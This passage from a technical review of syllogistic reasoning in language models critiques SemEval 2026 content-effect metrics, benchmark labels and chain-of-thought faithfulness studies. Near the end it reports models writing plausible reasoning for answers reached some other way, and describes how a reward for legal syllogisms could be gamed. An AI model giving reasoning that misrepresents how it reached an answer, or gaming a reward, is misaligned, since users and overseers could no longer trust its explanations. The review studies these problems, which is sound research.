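> Belief gap = ½ (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU|)
> Total content effect = ½ (validity gap + belief gap)

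SemEval calls the first two the intra-plausibility and cross-plausibility content effects. Two imaginary systems show how they behave.

| System | VB | VU | IB | IU | Validity gap | Belief gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "invalid" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Judges by belief alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The belief gap works as intended, because it is zero for a system that always gives the same answer. The validity gap does not isolate response bias, since judging by belief also raises it to 100. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so differences in opposite directions add up when they should cancel. Because the total combines the two gaps, a system that always gives the same answer can have a large "content effect" without being influenced by content.

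*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) provides a real example. In one set-up, a language model translated each argument into logical notation, and the solver Z3 decided whether the conclusion followed. Z3's decision does not depend on what an argument is about, but the reported total content effect was 26.3. The system was right on 98 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 97 percent of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were only 51 and 54 percent. On average, accuracy differed by about 45 points between invalid and valid arguments, and by about 2 points between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity.

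The errors began in the translation. In one valid argument, the model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as a statement that no humans are made of glass, and Z3 correctly found that the conclusion did not follow from that. Because only 24 of the 256 forms are valid, a misread argument usually ends up invalid, whether or not the original was valid.

Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of model and prompt vote, and used Z3 only when the vote was three to two. They expected close votes to reveal arguments where belief had misled some of the models. This method raised accuracy from 93.4 to 94.3 percent and lowered the total content effect from 3.4 to 2.9. In the group averages, however, the validity gap fell from about 5 points to under 1, while the belief gap stayed at about 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting a tendency to answer "valid".

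Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also combined a language model with a solver. A small Qwen3 model translated the arguments, and the theorem prover Prover9 checked whether they were valid. On 500 of the training arguments, this system was right 95.8 percent of the time, with a total content effect of 2.3. When the same model judged the arguments directly, it was right 84.2 percent of the time, with a content effect of 14.7.

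Another trial by the same team suggests that syntax errors, which have nothing to do with belief, can also raise the content effect, so those figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the solver removed the influence of belief. When the model had to write in Prover9's own notation instead of the more familiar LaTeX, 18 percent of its formulas contained syntax errors. Accuracy fell to 86 percent and the content effect rose to 12.2, probably because unreadable formulas ended up as "invalid" verdicts, as mistranslations did for Akinfaderin and Diallo. Without accuracy for each of the four groups, nobody can tell how much of the small model's 14.7 was due to belief.

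### The cost of a single error

SemEval ranked the systems by a score that combines accuracy with the total content effect:

> Score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

A perfect system scores 100. The English test set had only 191 arguments, about 48 in each group, and Kartáč and colleagues showed that this makes the score unreliable.

They considered a system with no bias at all, equally accurate in all four groups. In a small sample its errors will not fall evenly, so its measured accuracy will still differ from group to group. If a is its true accuracy and N the number of arguments in each group, chance alone produces this average content effect:

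> Expected content effect ≈ 200 √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

The formula comes from the standard deviation of a measured percentage, which for accuracy in one group is 100√(a(1 − a) ÷ N). The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation.

An unbiased system that is right 98 percent of the time has an expected content effect of about 2.3 on the English test, which cuts its score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions with simulations of unbiased systems and found that only four submissions showed a content effect that chance would not easily explain.

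The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) ranked an entry with four errors far above an entry with one. The first had an accuracy of 97.91 percent and scored 95.81, while the second had an accuracy of 99.48 percent and scored 57.68. The four-error entry's content effect was only 0.02, which is consistent with one error in each group, so that the errors almost cancelled out. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sensitivity to single errors. Changing one answer from a strong commercial model raised its accuracy to 100 percent and reduced its content effect from 1.06 to zero.

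Small differences in content effect are therefore weak evidence about belief. The content effect of Akinfaderin and Diallo's system fell from 3.4 to 2.9, but these figures came from batches of 192 arguments, for which the formula predicts about 4 without any bias. With about 1,000 arguments in each group, the expected effect for a 98-percent-accurate system would fall to 0.5. A test of that size is feasible because a program can generate syllogisms, but the labels would have to be correct.

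Some of SemEval's labels were wrong. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on the 500 training arguments and attributed ten of them to wrong labels. One argument stated that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, and concluded that no bird is not flightless. The conclusion follows, but the argument was labeled "invalid". They found no wrong labels in the test set, where six of their system's ten errors came from disagreements about how to read the logic.

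A disputed label can also make a model appear biased by belief. Muhamad and colleagues describe a model accepting the argument that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. They present this as a plausible conclusion that does not follow, and the official answer is "invalid". But the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if bikes exist, which the competition's version of logic assumes, so the model may have reasoned correctly. Kartáč and colleagues found the same problem in an argument about birds and animals, and explained that it fails only the formal definition of a syllogism, because one term appears in all three sentences.

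### Perfect scores by different methods

At least nine teams got a perfect score on the English test. One of them, Muhamad and colleagues, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash only to identify the three terms in each argument, replace them with letters, and rewrite the sentences in standard form, such as "All A are B". An ordinary program then worked out the mood and figure and answered "valid" if they appeared in a table of the 24 valid forms. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score from the same combination of extraction and lookup.

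In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) reached 100 percent without a table or a solver. They trained mDeBERTa, a language model far smaller than those behind chatbots, solely to classify arguments as valid or invalid. A program generated most of the training examples by filling the 256 forms with related nouns, unrelated nouns or meaningless symbols, so that believability did not indicate whether an argument was valid.

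Other teams that trained models did less well. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on arguments in which placeholders replaced real things. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation, and the best one scored 27.8. Outside the competition, some researchers have reduced content effects by adjusting a model's internal activity.

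| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Total content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Table of 24 forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Small trained classifier | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, tested by Muhamad and colleagues | The model itself | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Trained 7B model | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |

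Systems could get a perfect score without a symbolic tool, and using one did not guarantee a perfect score. Gemini 3 Flash on its own did better than the small Qwen3 model with a prover. Gemini's content effect of 2.1 is what the formula predicts for an unbiased system with the same accuracy, so this test gives no evidence that belief influenced its answers.

Arguments in languages other than English were harder for the systems to read. When Muhamad and colleagues skipped translation into English, their system made six errors on the multilingual test. In one French argument, "chien" stood for both "dog" and "canine", so the argument had two terms instead of three and the table no longer applied. When the test included both irrelevant premises and 12 languages, accuracy fell to around 90 percent for both their system and Shaikh and colleagues' system.

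The perfect scores also show that a system's answers can reveal little about how it produces them. On the English test, the table and the trained classifier gave the same 191 correct answers, whatever the arguments were about, and both would pass any check for belief bias on this material. But the table does no deduction. Logicians worked out long ago which forms are valid, and the program only finds the matching entry. The classifier's method is unknown. It may have learned something like the table, a general procedure, or a set of shortcuts that happen to work for all the forms in the test.

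A language model that answers every syllogism correctly could also have learned the equivalent of the table. That would still count as following the premises, and it would satisfy someone who, like Tal Linzen, mainly wants a procedure applied reliably. But it would not show that the model can work out whether an unfamiliar kind of argument is valid.

Arguments that do not fit the table can distinguish between these possibilities. If all robins are birds, all birds are animals and all animals need oxygen, then all robins need oxygen. Prover9 would confirm this, given a correct translation, but the lookup procedure that Muhamad and colleagues published would return "invalid", because it rejects any argument that does not have exactly two premises and a conclusion.

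## Same content, different form: quantifiers, order and wording

A language model may have limits like those of the lookup table. To check, researchers keep a syllogism's subject matter and change the quantifiers ("all", "no" and "some"), the order of the terms or premises, the number of premises, or the wording. Only some of these changes affect which conclusions follow from the premises.

Take the premises that all bakers are artists and that some bakers are chemists. They imply that some artists are chemists, because the bakers who are chemists are also artists.

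| Change | New version | Does "some artists are chemists" still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | *Some* bakers are artists | No |
| Order of terms in the "all" premise | All artists are bakers | No |
| Order of terms in the "some" premise | Some chemists are bakers | Yes |
| Order of premises | The premise about chemists comes first | Yes |
| Number of premises | All bakers are cooks, and all cooks are artists | Yes |
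| Irrelevant premise | Some dentists are singers | Yes |
| Wording | There is no baker who is not an artist | Yes |

### People and PaLM 2

Each premise can take one of four sentence types and one of two term orders, which gives 64 possible pairs of premises. A conclusion about the two outer terms follows from 27 of these pairs, and none follows from the other 37.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), Eisape, Tessler and colleagues gave all 64 premise pairs to PaLM 2, a family of Google models in four sizes, and compared the answers with those of 139 people. The terms were unrelated occupations, so knowledge of the world didn't help. The models had to think step by step and choose one of eight conclusions or "nothing follows".

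On the 27 premise pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75 percent of the time. The pairs the models got wrong were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually get wrong. However, the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest.

The order of terms also affected both people and models. The four pairs below state the same two facts, because "no artists are bakers" means the same as "no bakers are artists", and "some bakers are chemists" the same as "some chemists are bakers". The valid conclusion is always that some chemists are not artists. The percentages come from six studies of people that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled in 2012.

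| Premises | People who were right |
|---|---|
| No artists are bakers, some bakers are chemists | 8% |
| No bakers are artists, some bakers are chemists | 15% |
| No artists are bakers, some chemists are bakers | 21% |
| No bakers are artists, some chemists are bakers | 37% |

In the first row, the premises lead from artists to bakers to chemists, and people tend to draw a conclusion that starts with artists. In the last row, the chain starts with chemists, as the valid conclusion does. All four PaLM 2 models preferred conclusions that follow the chain, somewhat more strongly than people did. This preference has no logical basis, since someone who chose evenly among the valid conclusions for premises ordered like those in the first row would start with the first term only about 44 percent of the time.

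The models almost never answered "nothing follows", even for the 37 pairs where it was correct. The way Eisape and colleagues read the answers may partly explain this. A program searched up to 75 tokens of text for the exact wording of one of the nine options and discarded the text if it found none, so "we can't tell" would not have counted. "Nothing follows" became much more common when the researchers instead asked about each of the eight conclusions separately and inferred that answer if the model rejected them all.

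Eisape and colleagues also compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning. It represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and sometimes searches for a counterexample. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of simulations that often search for counterexamples, even when the comparison covered only wrong answers. Llama 2 models did not show this pattern in their wrong answers. The comparison left out the 37 premise pairs from which nothing follows, where searching for counterexamples matters most.

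### The atmosphere rule

Psychologists have proposed simpler explanations of people's errors. One of them, the atmosphere rule, goes back to Woodworth and Sells in 1935. It uses only the type of each premise and works like this:

1. Mark each premise plus for quantity if it begins with "all" or "no", and minus if it begins with "some".
2. Mark each premise plus for polarity if it is affirmative, and minus if it is negative.
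3. Give the conclusion a plus for quantity only if both premises have one, and do the same for polarity.
4. Turn the two marks back into a sentence. Plus and plus gives "all", plus and minus gives "no", minus and plus gives "some", and two minuses give "some are not".

For the robin argument, the rule correctly gives a conclusion with "all". The rule of thumb in the first section, which accepts "all" after two premises with "all", is a special case of it. Now take these premises:

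> No artists are bakers.
> All bakers are chemists.

Both premises have a plus for quantity, but the first has a minus for polarity, so the rule gives "no artists are chemists". This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist who does not bake. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. Most people make the mistake the rule predicts, and PaLM 2 models of every size did badly on this pair.

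Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, checked whether the rule predicts the errors of Llama models and of Pythia, a family of small research models. They gave Llama 3 8B the premises that all chickadees are winged animals and all birds are winged animals. No conclusion follows from these premises, but the model answered that all chickadees are birds, that all birds are chickadees, and that some birds are chickadees. Belief could explain the first conclusion but not the second, which is false. The rule predicts both because it does not specify which term comes first.

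Across the 37 premise pairs from which nothing follows, the rule predicted 83 percent of Llama 3 8B's wrong conclusions. It would predict only 25 percent of random ones, because it allows two of the eight possible conclusions for each pair. The model also did best where the rule happens to be right, since the rule fits 92 percent of the correct conclusions the model gave but only 62.5 percent of all correct conclusions.

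This is good evidence for something between following the premises and associating particular words. The answers depended on the premises, but only on part of the information in them. An experimenter who changed "all" to "some" and counted changed answers would mistake the atmosphere rule for reasoning from the premises, because the rule's conclusion changes too. Reversing "all bakers are artists" to "all artists are bakers" would distinguish the two, because the rule ignores which term comes first.

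The rule always produces a conclusion, which fits the model's failure to answer "nothing follows". Llama 3 8B was right on 71 percent of the premise pairs with a valid conclusion and on fewer than 1 percent of those without one. Five solved examples of the same form, each with the answer "nothing follows", raised the second figure only to 1.4 percent. A version of the model trained to follow instructions reached 30 percent without examples, compared with 41 percent for people.

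### Training on two premises and testing on four

Bertolazzi and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on syllogisms made of nonsense words. The trained Llama was right on at least 95 percent of the pairs with real words, whether or not a conclusion followed and whether or not it was believable. The atmosphere rule no longer predicted any of the model's mistakes on pairs where nothing follows.

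Pythia's results need more caution because an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one right conclusion. About 74 percent of the trained Pythia's answers contradicted themselves, mostly by combining "nothing follows" with a conclusion. Its accuracy on premise pairs with a valid conclusion was 91 percent under this rule, but 63 percent when only the first conclusion counted.

To test whether the training carried over to longer arguments, the researchers replaced a premise such as "all bakers are artists" with a chain such as "all bakers are cooks, all cooks are artists". They again used nonsense words. The models had trained only on pairs of premises.

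| Model | 2 premises | 3 premises | 4 premises | Performance drop ratio, 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained, step by step | 45% | 40% | 32% | 0.29 |
| Llama, five examples of other forms | 39% | 40% | 38% | 0.03 |
| Llama, trained | 99% | 94% | 85% | 0.14 |
| Pythia, untrained, step by step | 18% | 11% | 8% | 0.57 |
| Pythia, trained | 83% | 67% | 54% | 0.36 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues note that the trained models lost the most accuracy on longer arguments, and suggest that these models may have learned a more sophisticated kind of pattern matching. Their loss was the largest in percentage points, but the untrained models lost a larger share of their original accuracy. The trained Llama still scored 85 percent with four premises, which shows that it had learned something more general than a table of the 64 premise pairs. How general is unclear, because every longer argument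 used the same kind of chain. A model could learn to skip the middle links of a chain of "all" sentences and still fail when an argument needs two different kinds of step.

### Rewordings that change the logic

In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested how irrelevant premises and changes of wording affect models' judgments of arguments about human genes. One such argument is "every member of pathway F is a member of pathway G, gene *a* is a member of F, so *a* is a member of G". A pathway is a group of genes whose products work together. The researchers used seven argument schemes, each in four versions, and asked eight small open models from 2023 and 2024 whether the conclusion followed.

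When given no examples, only four of the models gave usable answers to most questions. Those four averaged 70 percent accuracy on the scheme above and 23 percent on arguments by elimination, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the simplest argument by elimination, every member of F is in G or H, no member of F is in G, and so every member of F is in H.

An error in the answer key may explain the score far below chance. In a printed example of elimination, the premises rule out every pathway except H, but the conclusion marked as true is that members of F are *not* in H. The formula printed with it has the correct conclusion. If the test contained the same error, models that followed the premises were marked wrong for it. Another possible explanation is that the models favored a negative conclusion after a negative premise, as the atmosphere rule predicts.

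Most of the four versions of each scheme are not logically equivalent, as the gene argument shows. Wysocka and colleagues nevertheless describe them as equivalent and conclude that the models are highly sensitive to surface wording.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Everything in F is in G, and *a* is in F | *a* is in G |
| Negation | Nothing in F is in G, and *a* is in F | *a* is not in G |
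| Complex | Everything in both F and H is in G, *a* is in F, and *a* is in H | *a* is in G |
| De Morgan | Everything in neither F nor H is in G, *a* is not in F, and *a* is not in H | *a* is in G |

The last two have an extra premise and need an extra step, so a model may do worse on them because of the logic rather than the wording. Some other schemes contain a true rewording, such as "not in both F and H" and "either not in F or not in H". Comparing only such pairs would be a fairer test of sensitivity to wording.

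Consistency across versions can also be misleading. Wysocka and colleagues report that only Gemma 7B handled every scheme and version effectively after seeing solved examples. It accepted nearly all the correct conclusions, but its 60 percent accuracy implies that it also accepted about 80 percent of the incorrect ones. Its consistency may therefore mostly reflect a bias toward accepting conclusions.

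Adding up to five irrelevant premises had little overall effect on the true-or-false answers. Without solved examples, the instruction-trained Gemma was 64 percent accurate with no irrelevant premises and 67 percent accurate on average across zero to five of them. On the same comparison, Mistral 7B went from 47 to 51 percent and the larger Mixtral from 52 to 51 percent. Only the basic Gemma clearly got worse, falling from 42 to 34 percent.

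Performance dropped more when the models also had to name the premises they had used. For the basic Gemma, the correlation between accuracy and the number of irrelevant premises was −0.95. However, adding premises makes this task harder even for a model that ignores the irrelevant ones. The instructions gave "True, P1, P2" as an example of the required format, so a model that copied the example would always name the right premises in a two-premise argument. It would seldom do so with five more premises added and all of them in random order.

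### When "all" does not imply "some"

An answer can be wrong in one system of logic and right in another. This argument is a variant of an example in Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*:

> All horses are mammals.
> All unicorns are horses.
> Therefore some unicorns are mammals.

Traditional logic accepts the argument because it assumes that a statement about all unicorns implies that there are some. Logicians call this assumption existential import. Modern logic, following the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole, drops the assumption:

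> All S are P: ∀x (Sx → Px), or "for every x, if x is S, then x is P"
> Some S are P: ∃x (Sx ∧ Px), or "there is an x that is both S and P"

If there are no unicorns, "all unicorns are horses" is true in modern logic because there is no unicorn that isn't a horse. "Some unicorns are mammals" is false, so the argument is invalid.

Of the 24 forms that traditional logic accepts, 15 are also valid in modern logic. The other nine are valid only if a particular term has members. That term is the conclusion's subject in five of them (as in the unicorn argument), the middle term in three, and the conclusion's predicate in one.

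Zang and colleagues tested models on 9,600 arguments in English and Chinese, spread evenly over the 24 forms. In half of them, the subject of the conclusion was something that does not exist. With *a* for the share of the arguments in the 15 forms that a model accepts, and *b* for the share in the other nine, the two scores are:

> Traditional score = (15a + 9b) ÷ 24
> Modern score = (15a + 9(1 − b)) ÷ 24

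A model that follows modern logic perfectly has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. It scores 100 percent by the modern standard but only 15 ÷ 24, or 62.5 percent, by the traditional one. GPT-5 got exactly these scores in both languages. Its errors by the traditional standard, more than a third of its answers, were all on the nine disputed forms.

We can also solve the formulas for *a* and *b* using a model's two scores. The figures below are for English arguments about things that exist, except in the last row.

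| Model | Traditional score | Modern score | Accepted, 15 forms | Accepted, 9 forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 63.0% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% | 69.6% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, imaginary subjects | 98.4% | 64.0% | 100% | 96% |

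Zang and colleagues conclude that models move from traditional to modern logic as they get larger and, more quickly, when they learn to reason at length. The evidence that models start out using traditional logic is weak. Every argument in the test is valid by the traditional standard, so a model that always answers "valid" gets a perfect traditional score. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model tested, did this. Without arguments that both systems reject, such as the one about mice and insects, the test can't be used to distinguish a model that uses traditional logic from one that accepts everything.

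GPT-5's answers are more informative because it had to tell the 15 forms from the nine, but a simple shortcut would do this equally well. In all nine disputed forms, the conclusion begins with "some" and neither premise does, while none of the 15 has this pattern. A model that rejected every argument with this pattern and accepted all the others would match GPT-5's score without checking how the terms are connected, and it would also accept the argument about mice.

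Adding the premise "there are unicorns" would help distinguish the two explanations. The unicorn argument would then be valid in both systems, so a model that had rejected it because unicorns don't exist should now accept it, while a model using the shortcut would still reject it.

Gemini 3 Pro's results are the strangest. The prompt told the models to consider whether each group was empty, yet Gemini accepted the disputed forms for things that do not exist and rejected them for things that do. The reverse would make sense. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when there are no instances to think about, but the real world is already a counterexample to an argument about unicorns, since it contains none. Whatever the cause, the logic Gemini applied depended on what the argument was about.

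Existential import affects other studies as well. Eisape and colleagues and Bertolazzi and colleagues both assume it in their answer keys, and five of the 27 pairs of premises with a valid conclusion depend on it. People average 7 percent correct on those five and 53 percent on the other 22. The pair about artists, bakers and chemists is one of the five, so in modern logic, which doesn't assume existential import, the correct answer is "nothing follows". The usual human answer, "no artists are chemists", is wrong with or without that assumption.

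The assumption may also explain some of the results for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which accepted only 43 percent of the valid arguments in the test by Poddar and colleagues. When Zang and colleagues tested it on English arguments about real things, it accepted 99 percent of those in the 15 forms and 2 percent of those in the nine. Some of its apparent errors in the test by Poddar and colleagues may therefore be correct under modern logic, depending on how many of the arguments had one of the nine forms.

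### Formal logic and everyday reasoning

In modern logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, which surprises most people. "All unicorns are horses" is true for the same reason. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) collects inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgment disagree. These are not syllogisms, but they raise the same question of which standard a model applies.

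The study used 20 problems for each of ten patterns. The reasoning models were always right on the four patterns where the two standards agree. For the other six, the table shows the percentage of answers that matched everyday judgment. The models without reasoning training were prompted to write out their steps.

| Inference | Formal logic | Everyday judgment | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
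| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Accept | Reject | 1% | 40% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Accept | Reject | 13% | 50% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Reject | Accept | 36% | 80% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Reject | Accept | 59% | 97% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Reject | Accept | 16% | 38% |
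| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Reject | Accept | 3% | 42% |

Ozeki and colleagues summarise the disagreement with a single number, calculated on these six patterns:

> Formalist bias = share of answers that match formal logic − share that match everyday judgment

It runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also told the models to use everyday interpretation in some trials and strict formal logic in others.

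| Model | No special instruction | Everyday instruction | Formal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss 120B (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
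| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

The Olmo and Qwen pairs are the best evidence that reasoning training makes models more formal, because both models in each pair were trained from the same base model. Their training also differed in other ways, so writing long chains of thought may not be the cause. Training on mathematics, where the formal reading of "if" is standard, could have the same effect.

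The instructions greatly affected the answers. When told to use formal logic, the ordinary Olmo and Qwen models became almost as formal as their reasoning versions, so they could already apply the formal rules. When told to use everyday interpretation, Olmo Think gave more everyday answers than Olmo Instruct. For these models, the bias looks more like a default reading of the question than a limit on what they can do. The two gpt-oss models changed less and still gave formal answers about half the time when told to use everyday interpretation.

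Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels. Logic experts chose the problems to represent patterns well known from linguistics and philosophy, but nobody has tested the individual problems on large numbers of ordinary people. A careful person might also take the prompt's question, whether one statement "follows from" another, as one about formal logic.

A formal answer to the blue-car problem is at least evidence against reliance on familiar associations, because arithmetic and parked cars are unrelated. We would also expect this answer from a model that follows its premises and reads "if" as logicians do. But a model could also give it after learning from textbooks that this pattern is valid, without being able to work out why.

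The uneven results suggest that the models rely on a collection of learned habits rather than one general procedure. In standard formal logic, the inferences about cake and about rain or snow have the same structure, "possibly A or B, therefore possibly A", because permission is treated as a kind of possibility. A model that applied this logic consistently would reject both equally often. The reasoning models accepted the cake inference 36 percent of the time and the rain or snow inference 59 percent of the time.

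Formal validity is also not always the right standard for judging whether a model has followed a premise. If a statute says that a court may impose a fine or a prison sentence, a lawyer would conclude that the court may impose a fine. A model that rejects this conclusion, as the reasoning models usually did in the cake example, applies formal logic correctly but is wrong about what the statute permits.

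## Whether written reasoning steps produce the answer

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. Many models also write out their reasoning, but that text may not show how they reached the answer, even when it contains a rule, a fact and a conclusion. A model can write correct major and minor premises about the stolen phone, then answer "theft" for a reason unrelated to either.

### Getting a model to write syllogisms

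The syllogism prompt that Jiang and Yang gave GPT-3 in 2023 seems to have affected which facts the model mentioned. In the phone theft case, with the step-by-step prompt, the model listed A's taking of the phone, A's surrender to the police and a letter from B expressing understanding. It then found A guilty of "theft and surrender", although surrendering is not a crime. With the syllogism prompt, it wrote a rule on theft, kept only the fact that matched the rule, and answered "theft". The rule may have guided that selection, or the model may have produced the answer "theft" first and then written a rule and a fact to match.

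*SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits answering a question into five stages. The model explains the question, states a general rule, identifies which fact about the case it needs, states that fact, and finally combines the rule and the fact. In the last stage it receives the question and these two premises, but not the background passage that came with the question. Anything the answer takes from the passage must therefore come through the premises, though the model can still answer from memory.

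One of the paper's examples asks which of "bib", "job" and "sob" does not rhyme with the others. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose "job". With the five stages, it wrote the major premise that rhyming words have similar endings and the minor premise that "bib" ends differently from the others, then concluded "bib". The answer is right, but it was already in the minor premise, so the final deduction added almost nothing.

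Wan and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On 2,224 science questions, DeepSeek-V2 scored 91.8 percent with all five stages and 90.9 percent without the major premise, the general rule that makes the argument a syllogism. That difference, about 20 questions, was smaller than for any other part they removed. Removing the minor premise lowered the score by 2.0 or 4.1 points, depending on which of two conflicting tables is right.

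Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, trained models to write legal syllogisms instead of only prompting for them. Their system, SyLeR, retrieves a statute and three precedents for each question. For the first round of training, GPT-4o wrote ten sample syllogisms per question with the correct answer in front of it, so the examples were themselves built backwards from the answer. In the second round, the model wrote its own syllogisms and earned a reward for each:

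> Reward = similarity of major premise to retrieved law + similarity of minor premise to question + similarity of conclusion to reference answer

Text that was not in the form of a syllogism earned no reward, but no part of the reward depended on whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A model could copy the statute, restate the facts and add an answer it had reached some other way, and still score well.

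| Method | Model and test | Comparison | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal syllogism prompt | GPT-3, criminal charges | Plain prompt | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| SR-FoT | DeepSeek-V2, science questions | Step-by-step prompt | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| SyLeR | Qwen2 7B, law-exam questions | Training on retrieved law and answers | 33.7 | 36.0 |

SyLeR's figures measure how many words a response shares with a reference answer, not accuracy. The gain for SR-FoT is the largest of nine. Wan and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions and found improvements of 0.5 to 3.2 points over step-by-step prompting.

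A higher score does not show that a model followed its steps. Writing a syllogism puts useful words in front of the model, as the legal prompt does. It also gives the model more computation before it answers, which could help even if the premises did not lead to the conclusion. And the model could have answered most of the questions without steps. DeepSeek-V2 got 87.0 percent of the science questions right when it answered directly, so it must have got at least 78.8 percent right both with and without steps.

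Reading the written steps does not show whether they produced the answer either, because a model can write a good argument for an answer it already had. Human checks have instead measured the quality of the argument. Wan and colleagues checked 150 samples by hand and judged the reasoning sound in 135 of those written with SR-FoT, compared with 122 written with ordinary step-by-step prompting. People who rated SyLeR's responses gave them 4.59 out of 5 for logic, compared with 4.26 for a model trained on ordinary reasoning text.

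In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and preliminary evidence suggests that the models leaned towards "yes" before writing them. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13 percent for one model in commercial use, but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length.

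### Altering a written step

A more direct test is to change a step after the model has written it and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this into a score for each step. They cut the reasoning off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability P that the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full reasoning. They do this with the original step and with an altered one, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those altered too:

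> N = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with earlier steps intact
> S = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with earlier steps altered
> Score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model needs the step. N can be low just because an earlier step contains the same information, so S measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier steps no longer support that answer.

In mathematics problems, the researchers changed the numbers in a step by up to 3. If a step had no numbers, they deleted it. For everyday questions, they had GPT-5 rewrite the reasoning to be subtly wrong. In a question about where to find magazines, for example, it changed "bookstores" to "train stations".

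This example applies the method to a syllogism, using invented probabilities. A model reads the facts of the stolen-phone case and writes three steps, which the experimenter can alter.

| Step | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Taking property unnoticed is theft, and getting it handed over by lying is fraud | The names "theft" and "fraud" change places |
| Minor premise | A took the phone without B noticing | A lied, and B handed the phone over |
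| Conclusion | A committed theft | A committed fraud |

To score the minor premise, the experimenter stops the model after the second step and reads the probability of "theft" in four conditions.

| Major premise | Minor premise | Model that follows its written premises | Model that ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.05 | 0.95 |
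| Altered | Altered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the model that follows its premises, N is 0.90 and S is −0.90. Under the exchanged names, lying to get the phone is called theft, so the two alterations cancel out and S is negative. The score is 0.90 because the formula uses the absolute value of S. For the other model, N is 0.01, S is zero and the score is 0.005.

The major premise has no earlier steps, so it needs only one comparison. Altering it might lower the probability of "theft" from 0.95 to 0.05 in the first model and leave it at 0.95 in the second, for scores of 0.90 and zero. Both models, however, might simply repeat the charge they wrote in the conclusion. If altering the conclusion lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.10 regardless of the earlier steps, both models score 0.88 for it. A high score for the conclusion therefore doesn't show whether a model used deduction, which would require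 high scores for the premises.

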